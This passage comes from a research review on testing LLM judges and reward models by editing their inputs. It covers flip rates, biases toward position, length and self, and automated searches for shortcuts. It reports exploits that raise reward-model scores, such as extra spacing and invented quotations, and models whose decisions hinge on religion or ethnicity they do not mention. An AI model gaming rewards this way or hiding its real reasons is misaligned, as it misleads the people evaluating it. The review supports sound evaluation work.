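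Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, built a tool that measures this noise along with the effects of edits. It reports three rates:

- The repeat flip rate is how often verdicts differ when the judge sees the same unedited item again.
- The invariant flip rate is how often an edit that should make no difference changes the verdict.
- The degradation detection rate is how often the verdict gets worse after an edit that damages the answer or leaves it short of a new requirement.

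A separate model checks the LLM-written edits before the judge sees them. The researchers tested three judges on three tasks, using edits from two LLMs. The ranges in the table cover both sets of edits.

| Task | Judge | Repeat flips | Flips after harmless edits | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring chats from 1 to 10 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 62.9–65.4% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65.4–68.9% |
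| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47.4–53.0% |
| Comparing answers based on web searches | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2–5.3% | 10.5% | not tested |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.6–2.6% | 8.1–8.6% | not tested |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.3–0.4% | 13.8–16.0% | not tested |
| Marking school mathematics | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41.1–54.9% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6–67.6% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9.2–10.0% |

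When comparing search answers, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict after 10.5% of harmless edits, but rerunning it on unedited answers would produce about half that many changes. Gemma changed its verdict after 14% to 16% of harmless edits, and nearly all of those changes came from the edits, because it almost never changed its verdict on a rerun.

A low flip rate isn't always good either. Gemma was the steadiest judge of chats, but it missed about half of the damaged ones. In mathematics, its verdicts were right on about 90% of the original items, but it noticed only about 10% of the damaged answers.

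The detection rates are less certain than the flip rates. Switching the LLM that wrote the edits changed the detection rate by 7.5 points on average but the flip rate for harmless edits by only 0.5, probably because some damaging edits did more harm than others.

The tool can also edit the judge's instructions. Changing only the order of the rubric's criteria flipped 15.9% of DeepSeek's chat scores, compared with 4.0% when the same prompt was rerun, and one chat's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. The harmless edits in this test did not include padding, because the rubric rewarded depth.

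Rerunning a judge on unchanged text shows how noisy it is, but some judges react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they reworded a sentence and left the gender alone. They therefore recommend comparing each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text.

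Yang, Levy and colleagues used this comparison to re-examine an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on treatment advice. Only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect, and chance would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The comparison did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They also recommend comparing the probabilities a model assigns to its answers where possible, because a flip rate misses real changes such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

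### Moral dilemmas

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used rewriting to test moral verdicts. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash made three kinds of edit:

- Surface edits removed a sentence or changed or added a trivial detail, such as the weather.
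- Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".
- Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang.

Two people checked 100 of the rewrites. They agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict, and 94% passed every check. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasion edits 10.8% and point-of-view edits 24.3%. A model's verdicts on the unedited post differed across three runs in 8.3% of cases, which the researchers used as the noise floor.

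That floor is probably too high for a fair comparison. The researchers compared one verdict on each edited post with the majority of three verdicts on the original. Another run on the original would differ from that majority less often than the three runs differed among themselves, about 3% to 6% of the time by a rough calculation. Even the surface edits may therefore have had a small real effect.

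The direction of the flips also matters, because random flips should roughly balance, while a cue that matters can push verdicts one way. When the narrator mentioned that other people blamed them, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. This may be reasonable, since other people's opinions are some evidence. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share by 1.9 points, although the researchers expected it to help the narrator. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed no one, but they all blamed him when the denial was added.

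The 24.3% is well above what noise could plausibly explain, but those edits also changed the post's closing question and vocabulary, so the point of view may not explain all of it. Changing the judging instructions had about as large an effect. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%.

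### Which single verdicts can be trusted

These rates describe a judge's behaviour across many items, but a developer often has to decide whether to rely on a single verdict. Running the judge several times on the same item helps. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's verdict on a dilemma was about twice as likely to flip after an edit when its repeated verdicts varied a lot as when they varied little.

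Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, go further and estimate the risk of error in each verdict from a panel of LLM judges, without using correct labels. Let *p*<sub>ijc</sub> be the probability that judge *j* assigns to answer A being better on item *i*, under condition *c*. The condition might be the original prompt, a swapped order of answers or a stricter rubric. They fit the model

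log(*p*<sub>ijc</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>ijc</sub>)) = *a*<sub>j</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>c</sub> + κ<sub>jc</sub> + error.

Here *q*<sub>i</sub> is the panel's shared preference on the item, *a*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the judge follows it, and *b*<sub>j</sub> is the judge's general lean towards A. The condition shifts the whole panel by δ<sub>c</sub> and this judge by a further κ<sub>jc</sub>.

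From this model, Ba and colleagues calculate three warning signs for each item: how undecided the panel is (*U*), how unsure or out of line with the others its individual judges are (*C*), and how much changes of condition affect it (*S*). They convert each sign into a percentile *z* between 0 and 1 and combine them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*<sub>U</sub>)(1 − *z*<sub>C</sub>)(1 − *z*<sub>S</sub>)]<sup>1/3</sup>.

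For example, one item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.794, and the panel's verdict was wrong. On another item, the judges were unanimous but also wrong. Counting votes would have made that verdict look safe, but its risk was 0.967 because it was extremely sensitive to changes of condition.

On human comparisons of chatbots, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 34.3% of all items and 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, those error rates were 23.0% and 6.2%. Across five benchmarks, a wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a right one about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best simpler measure. The method is useful for choosing which verdicts a person should review, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest are right. If every judge confidently prefers longer answers, whatever the order or rubric,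 their shared mistakes can get low risk scores.

### Position, length and style

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests judges for 12 biases. It starts from pairs of answers that people have compared. To test for bias toward a feature such as length, Gemini 2.0 Flash removes that feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the rewritten answers, and the researchers discard any pair in which the originally better answer no longer wins. For length, 291 of 500 pairs remained. To test for position bias, the researchers only swap the order of the answers.

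The bias sensitivity rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The table gives this rate for three biases, along with accuracy on the unchanged pairs. The last two judges are reward models that score one answer at a time, so position bias doesn't apply to them.

| Judge | Accuracy | Length | Position | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 52.8% | 41.1% |
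| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 13.0% | 25.4% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 22.5% | 7.9% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 22.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 83.0% | 15.5% | – | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | – | 35.2% |

The two reward models are almost equally accurate, but the one in the last row is more than twice as sensitive to length. Across all the biases that apply to them, their rates are 11.4% and 23.3%.

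These rates include noise, because a judge can also change a correct verdict on a plain rerun. Zhou and colleagues report flips in both directions. If the flips were only noise, about as many verdicts would become right as became wrong. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became right. For Claude the counts were 384 and 291, a net loss of only 93 out of 4,504 verdicts. A small net loss doesn't rule out a real bias, though, because a judge that prefers whichever answer comes second will give more correct verdicts when the better answer moves there.

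All of these judges are from 2025 or earlier. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in a set that included newer judges.

A correlation between length and verdict doesn't show that length affects the verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares two versions of a judge built on Gemma. Length and style were the best predictors of which texts the two versions scored differently. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps between the two versions' scores and had an LLM shorten them by about 30% without dropping technical claims or numbers. Separately, the LLM removed hedging and emphasis while keeping the length the same. Neither change had a detectable effect on the gap, and the results rule out effects larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. The gap must therefore come from something else that accompanied length and style.

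Other tests add a label, such as an author's name or a date, and check whether the judges' written rationales mention its influence.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text that its own model wrote. Editing can't easily isolate authorship, so researchers have several models write texts and then have the same models judge them all. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment of this kind, in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. He modelled the share of cases in which judge *j* preferred writer *i*'s text to the human one as

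*y*<sub>ij</sub> = μ + *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> + γ[*i* = *j*] + error.

The term *a*<sub>i</sub> measures how appealing the writer's text is to every judge, *b*<sub>j</sub> measures how much the judge likes AI text in general, and γ measures the judge's extra preference for its own text.

Żatuchin estimated γ at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data show no clear self-preference. The models' shared preference for AI text was far larger. All five models, which date from 2024 or earlier, chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

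Position bias can hide self-preference or be mistaken for it. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time. That figure rose to 83% when Żatuchin excluded the cases in which the model picked the same position in both orders.

Other studies in Żatuchin's review disagree about whether judges prefer their own answers. One tested 20 judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own and nine favoured other models'. Another found that strong judges often prefer their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers are right. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) argues that the bias is clearest when models score or compare free-form text. Some studies find that judges favour models from their own family by roughly 3 to 12 points, so a developer who wants an independent judge should probably choose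 one from another family.

### When the rewrite is at fault

A rewrite can change the quality of an answer along with its style. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses an older set of GPT-4 rewrites that add rich formatting or references, and warns that these can also rephrase or expand the answer. If a judge prefers the expanded version, it may be responding to better content.

Human votes on the same pairs help to separate these cases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrite to make answers longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like lists. For each property, three people voted on each of 100 pairs. Models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, which would suggest a severe bias if people hadn't mostly preferred the lists too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with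 more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Edits meant to change the verdict can also fail. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral 7B wrote one answer to satisfy a rubric and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5 7B judged both. Across 493 pairs, Qwen judged both answers correctly 37.7% of the time, reversed the verdicts 17.8% of the time, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but both models are small, so some of these errors may still come from Mistral's answers rather than Qwen's judgments.

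Some properties don't apply to every text. A question about how to fold clothes, for example, has no clear sentiment. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite such a question twice, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". A judge's reaction to that phrase is weak evidence of how it treats negative answers in general.

The shared preference for AI text may raise the score of a person's answer once an LLM has rewritten it, even if the judge doesn't recognise the author. A double rewrite helps because both versions then come from the LLM, but the result only describes how the judge treats machine-written prose. If politeness counts for more or less in human prose, RATE's assumption that side effects simply add to the score fails. It also helps to keep the rewriting model off the panel of judges, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did with Gemini.

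## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

A developer who suspects that a judge favours long answers can lengthen some answers and check whether the verdicts change. Few developers would think to test the effect of putting three spaces between words, yet at least one leading reward model gave such text higher scores on some kinds of question. Several systems from 2026 automate the search for unexpected shortcuts like this. A language model reads examples and proposes properties that might matter, statistical tests remove the weak proposals, and edited inputs show which of the remaining properties change verdicts.

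### Rules written as code

The UNMASK system, by Ravuru and Srivastava, starts with 5,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI. GPT-4o receives them 40 at a time, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It has to write each pattern as a line of Python that is true or false for any pair. One rule is true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. A program can then apply the rule consistently to every pair. LLMs are less dependable at this. The best of three that the researchers tried matched the program's answer about whether a pattern was present 94% of the time.

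GPT-4o produced 625 candidate rules. Removing those with near-duplicate descriptions left 395. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After this step, 301 remained. Merging similar rules that were true of mostly the same examples left 172.

For each rule and label, UNMASK then calculates an odds ratio. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of examples with the label when the rule is true, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share when it is false,

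odds ratio = [*p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] / [*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)].

About 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the others, so the odds ratio is (0.53/0.47) / (0.28/0.72), or about 2.9. A rule stays in the search only if it has an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant link to the label, first on 70% of the examples and then on the remaining 30%. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 combinations, so some will look significant by chance, but few of those should pass the second test. Ravuru and Srivastava then removed rules that were too common or too inaccurate to be useful and kept the ten with the best overall scores.

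So far the search has examined only the data. The next step screens each rule on counter-examples, where the rule applies but the label it predicts is wrong. A model that relies on the rule should give that label too often in these cases. All ten rules passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, so it removed none of them.

In the last step, GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. A program checks that the rule is now false, and Qwen labels the new pair without seeing the old label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A person who audited 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second task, found that 94 had kept the correct label. UNMASK confirms a rule if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

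Nine of the ten rules passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten rules, with the average drop for BERT.

| Rule | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Drop (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words. | Implied | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise. | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation word. | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
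| The sentences contain absolute words of opposite meaning. | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
| The premise has "there", "is", "are" or "was", and the hypothesis has "no" or "none". | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| The premise has "always", "all" or "every", and the hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no". | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The first and third rules resemble shortcuts that researchers had already found by hand in work such as HANS, which suggests that the search works. The last rule had the highest odds ratio, but UNMASK did not confirm it on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as models not using a strong correlation in their training data.

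The evidence for that reading is thin. The rule applies to so few examples that the test had only 27 edited pairs, and the researchers calculated that a test that small would detect an effect of the observed size only 34% of the time. The estimated drop of 7.4 points is larger than the drop for two of the rules that UNMASK confirmed. Nearly every pair that fits this rule also fits the broader rule about absolute words of opposite meaning, which BERT used. The test therefore leaves open whether the models used the narrower rule. The claim that RoBERTa ignored three rules that BERT used is somewhat better supported, because RoBERTa's drops stayed below 3 points in all three training runs.

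A rule's description can also differ from its code. UNMASK describes one confirmed rule as contradictory absolute terms in the two sentences. The code returns true whenever exactly one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the two sentences don't contradict each other. Anyone who plans to act on a finding should read the code.

### When the correlation is the task

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same search on two collections of film reviews. The surviving rules were lists of words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" for praise, with an average odds ratio of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty rules had enough examples to test by editing, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. The edits changed the probability by less than 1 percentage point on average.

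The researchers expected this, because words like "superb" express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. The design of the edits probably contributed too. An edit that removes "superb" has to keep the review positive, so the praise must come from other text, and the classifier can respond to that. The result therefore shows that the classifier doesn't depend on these particular words, but it could still depend on words of praise in general.

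On a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, UNMASK confirmed all ten rules on both models. Six of the rules concerned terms such as names of races, religions or sexual orientations, and removing these lowered the probability of a "toxic" verdict by more than 40 points. Most people would call relying on such terms a shortcut. The largest drop, 67 points on BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would accept as a reason for calling a comment toxic. The search found both kinds of reasons that affected the verdicts, and someone still had to compare them with a standard to tell which were shortcuts.

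UNMASK can also run without a model to test. Ravuru and Srivastava applied its first stages to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In its Focus section, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the mathematics section, answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" tended to be preferred (odds ratio 22.7). In the safety section, answers that refused a request mentioning personal information tended to be preferred (odds ratio 161), but refusing may be right in those cases, so this pattern may not be a shortcut. In another section, naming the school houses in *Harry Potter* predicted the preferred answer, probably because of the questions the benchmark happens to include.

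These facts describe a benchmark, and no editing experiment has linked them to any reward model's scores. A developer can still use them as a list of edits to try.

### Factors a model acts on but doesn't mention

An LLM that makes decisions usually writes some reasoning first, so a search can also compare what changes the decision with what the model mentions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a search for what they call unverbalised biases. For each candidate concept *c*, an LLM writes two versions of every input, one that promotes the concept and one that removes or weakens it. Let *b* be the number of inputs that the tested model accepts only in the first version, and *d* the number it accepts only in the second. The concept is an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

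1. *b* and *d* differ by more than chance would explain.
2. The model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

Dismissing a fact from the application as irrelevant counts as citing it, but only repeating the fact doesn't. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input, without implying a moral judgment. A detected bias might be discrimination or a sensible criterion that the model didn't write down.

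The search first sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and proposes concepts, without seeing the tested model's answers. A second LLM writes the paired versions. A third LLM checks for pairs that differ in more than the intended concept, and this check removed 42% of the candidate concepts.

The researchers used McNemar's test for the first condition. It ignores the pairs in which both versions got the same decision. As the manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions* explains, the null hypothesis is that flips in the two directions are equally likely. The usual statistic is

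χ² = (*b* − *d*)² / (*b* + *d*).

A model that is merely noisy can therefore flip often without failing the test.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. In one loan case, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income. It approved the other, which had the same debt and income, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt. Overall, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped.

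Ethnicity had a larger effect on the same model, at 6.0 points. One applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved him. Judging from the reported *p*-value, the decision flipped in about 150 of the 1,490 pairs tested, roughly 120 in one direction and 30 in the other.

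The search found 52 unverbalised biases, with shifts of 1.5 to 6.0 points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured the minority group. Earlier researchers had found biases of this kind by hand on the same hiring data, but the search also found some that they had not looked for. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal English.

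To see how many biases the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour particular concepts without mentioning them. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases. It missed the other six because the LLM that checked for mentions wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the concept.

The 30% threshold suits the question these researchers asked, but a developer looking for shortcuts in general should also keep the concepts that the model mentions. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unverbalised biases, partly because it often wrote openly about applicants' demographics. In admissions, it wrote that one applicant "adds diversity value". If the developer's standard rules out that reason, it is unacceptable even when the model states it openly.

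### How many edited pairs a search needs

Each idea a search tests is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests 50 properties that have no effect, each at the usual 5% threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each property would need a *p*-value below 0.05/50 = 0.001. Arcuschin and colleagues used this correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

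UNMASK uses a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to choose its rules. The procedure ranks the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose *p*-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and accepts every result up to that rank. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%. It suits an early stage, where a false lead only wastes some edits.

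A stricter threshold requires more data. The *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

*n* = [*z*<sub>α/2</sub> √*p*<sub>d</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub> √(*p*<sub>d</sub> − δ²)]² / δ².

Here *p*<sub>d</sub> is the share of pairs that flip in either direction, and δ is the net shift. The values of *z* come from the normal distribution and depend on the significance threshold and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. For a net shift of 3 points when 10% of pairs flip, with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05,

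*n* = [1.96 × √0.1 + 0.84 × √(0.1 − 0.0009)]² / 0.0009 ≈ 870.

Correcting for 50 hypotheses raises the first *z* from 1.96 to 3.29 and the number of pairs to about 1,890. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Net shift | Pairs that flip | Hypotheses | Pairs needed for each hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% | 1 | 870 |
| 3 points | 10% | 50 | 1,890 |
| 3 points | 10% | 190 | 2,240 |
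| 3 points | 20% | 50 | 3,790 |
| 1 point | 10% | 50 | 17,070 |

Testing 190 hypotheses instead of 50 increases the number of pairs needed for each one by less than a fifth. Noise increases it more. If a judge's random flips double the share of pairs that flip, the developer needs twice as many pairs to find the same net shift. Looking for small effects increases the number of pairs the most.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 concepts for each model, and their hiring data had only 1,336 inputs. The search could easily have missed shifts of 2 or 3 points in that data, so a concept missing from the results may still matter. To reduce the number of model calls, they tested in stages, starting with 200 inputs and doubling the number each time. Repeated testing would normally raise the false-alarm rate, so they required much stronger evidence to stop early. With a final threshold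 of 0.001, a concept needs a *p*-value of about 0.000003 for its testing to stop halfway through the data. They also dropped a concept once it had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the model calls.

They suggest reading their estimated shifts as lower bounds because strict tests suppress borderline results, but I doubt this. Strict tests do reduce the number of biases found, but the estimates that pass tend to be too high, because some passed partly by chance. About a third of the 52 confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. The intervals are too wide because the method used to compute them is meant for two independent groups and ignores the pairing. For Claude's ethnicity bias, the published interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, while one that used the pairing would run from about 4.4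 to 7.6.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which searches for unknown biases in LLM judges, does not correct for multiple tests. It starts from seven known biases. A larger model adds these to the worse answer in each pair, collects the judge's explanations of its wrong verdicts, and derives new candidate biases from them. The system accepts a candidate if adding it to the worse answers raises the judge's error rate on a test set by any amount. A rewrite with no real effect would pass this test about half the time.

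The accepted biases raised error rates by an average of 6.9 points across seven small judges, so many of them are probably real. But the researchers measured that rise on the same questions they had used to select the biases, which inflates it. BiasScope lists 48 biases for the weakest judge and 19 for one of the stronger ones, and some entries on both lists are likely to be noise. Testing the accepted biases again on new questions would show how many.

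### Searching for what a reward model rewards

Reward models don't write out their reasoning, but an LLM can use their scores to propose possible biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, showed an LLM several answers to the same prompt with their scores and asked what the higher-scoring answers had in common. A second LLM then added each proposed attribute to some answers and removed it from others. They kept the attributes that raised the reward model's scores but made the answers worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human judgment. An LLM then wrote variations on those attributes, and the cycle repeated.

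The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. This is how the search arrived at three spaces between words, on questions about the assistant's political opinions:

| Step | Attribute | Average change in reward | How often Claude preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
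| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first idea came from a chance typing error in one of the sampled answers. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with such errors, so a search that tested only the original proposals would have stopped there.

Across 20 topics, Wang and colleagues found 17 candidates and tested them on new prompts, using three LLMs to make the edits. Ten held up for both the reward model and Claude. One of them was adding an unsourced quotation from a named official to an answer about an event that never happened. The researchers then tested the broader practice of adding invented details that weren't obviously wrong. These details raised the reward by 2.5 on average, but Claude preferred the answers containing them only 16% of the time. The search had found a narrow case of a more general fault, so wider versions of whatever a search finds are worth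 testing.

RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, trains a model to propose possible reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. GPT-4o first writes example reasons, and a smaller model learns to imitate it. The smaller model then proposes several reasons for each new pair of answers. For each reason, an LLM adds the property described to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it, the reason becomes a positive example for further training. Otherwise, it becomes a negative example.

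Training raised the share of proposed reasons that passed in both directions from 32% to 48% on one reward model, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. Across three reward models and three sizes of explainer, the share after training was between 38% and 48%. More than half of the trained explainer's reasons failed at least one edit, so a developer should treat them as candidates. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach from OpenAI that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable rubric.

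He and colleagues applied their explainer to 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and summarised the results as six suspect preferences. The reward model seemed to favour padding, prestigious-sounding language, repetition of the user's own details, material beyond what the user asked for, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The differences can be tiny. For example, changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy" makes it more assertive. The explainer's training data included examples from two collections of known reward-model faults, so the search was not entirely open-ended.

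They then added these properties to rejected answers and trained the reward model to go on rejecting them. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on targeting these properties. The evidence that targeting helps is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where the score rose from 69.0 to 74.5 with the targeted data and only to 70.1 with ordinary data.

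### What these searches miss

UNMASK can find only shortcuts that can be written as a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic, style and anything else that depends on meaning. In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate rules predicted which answer was preferred. That part may contain no shortcuts, or it may contain some that such rules can't describe. The other systems describe properties in ordinary language, which covers more, but they depend on an LLM to recognise and edit each property consistently. Searching a model's internal activations, for instance with sparse autoencoders, doesn't require putting the property into words first.

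Every search also depends on what the proposing model suggests. In the toxicity data, UNMASK found terms for six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". Wang and colleagues tested this weakness by giving a reward model preferences for three known attributes, such as opening with "Sure". The LLM proposed the right attribute most reliably when the sample had a fair share of answers both with and without it. It is unlikely to notice a property that all or none of the samples have.

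A second proposer helps only if it proposes different candidates. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the open model's candidates included nine of the ten final rules, so the two models would probably miss many of the same properties. People can add their own candidates to these systems, and someone who knows the task well may suggest properties that no LLM would.

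Finally, an edit can change several things at once. One of UNMASK's sentence pairs concerned temples in Nepal, and its hypothesis included the words "neither", "nor" and "no one". A single edit made four rules false, so it is unclear how much each one contributed to any change in the verdict. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured drop as an upper limit for each rule. The edited hypothesis also still contained a negation, "cannot", which is missing from the negation rule's word list. If BERT responds to negation in general, an edit like this would understate that effect.

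Checks on the edits reduce this problem but can't remove it. Arcuschin and colleagues note that a female name may suggest a different occupation as well as a different gender, which could affect even the direction of the measured bias. Once a search has found a candidate shortcut, a developer can write several edits for it by hand and see whether they all move the verdict the same way.

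## Grading the judge's written rationale

Many AI judges write an explanation before giving a verdict, and a developer can grade that explanation much as an examiner marks the working in a maths exam. The usual method is to check the reasons given for correct verdicts only. This requires no edited inputs, but the developer needs something to check the reasons against. The grade covers only what the judge wrote, so the developer needs further experiments to find out whether the written reason led to the verdict.

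### Physicians reading correct answers

At first, experts graded the rationales. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to answer in three separate sections, describing the picture, recalling relevant medical knowledge and reasoning towards an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties marked every section, using the journal's official explanations as a guide.

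GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians when they could not look anything up. But 35.5% of its correct answers, about 60 of 169, had a flaw in at least one section of the rationale. The image descriptions were flawed most often, in 27.2% of the correct answers. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that the two skin lesions shown had the same cause.

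The results of expert marking depend on the expert. When a second physician marked 34 of the cases, the two markers agreed only moderately on the picture descriptions (kappa of 0.47). The physicians who did best on the quiz also tended to find the most flaws in GPT-4V's correct answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 across the nine specialties. Some specialties may have had more flaws to find, but a low count could also mean that the marker missed some. Expert marking is also slow and expensive, so more recent studies have LLMs do most of it.

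### Checking for the decisive reason

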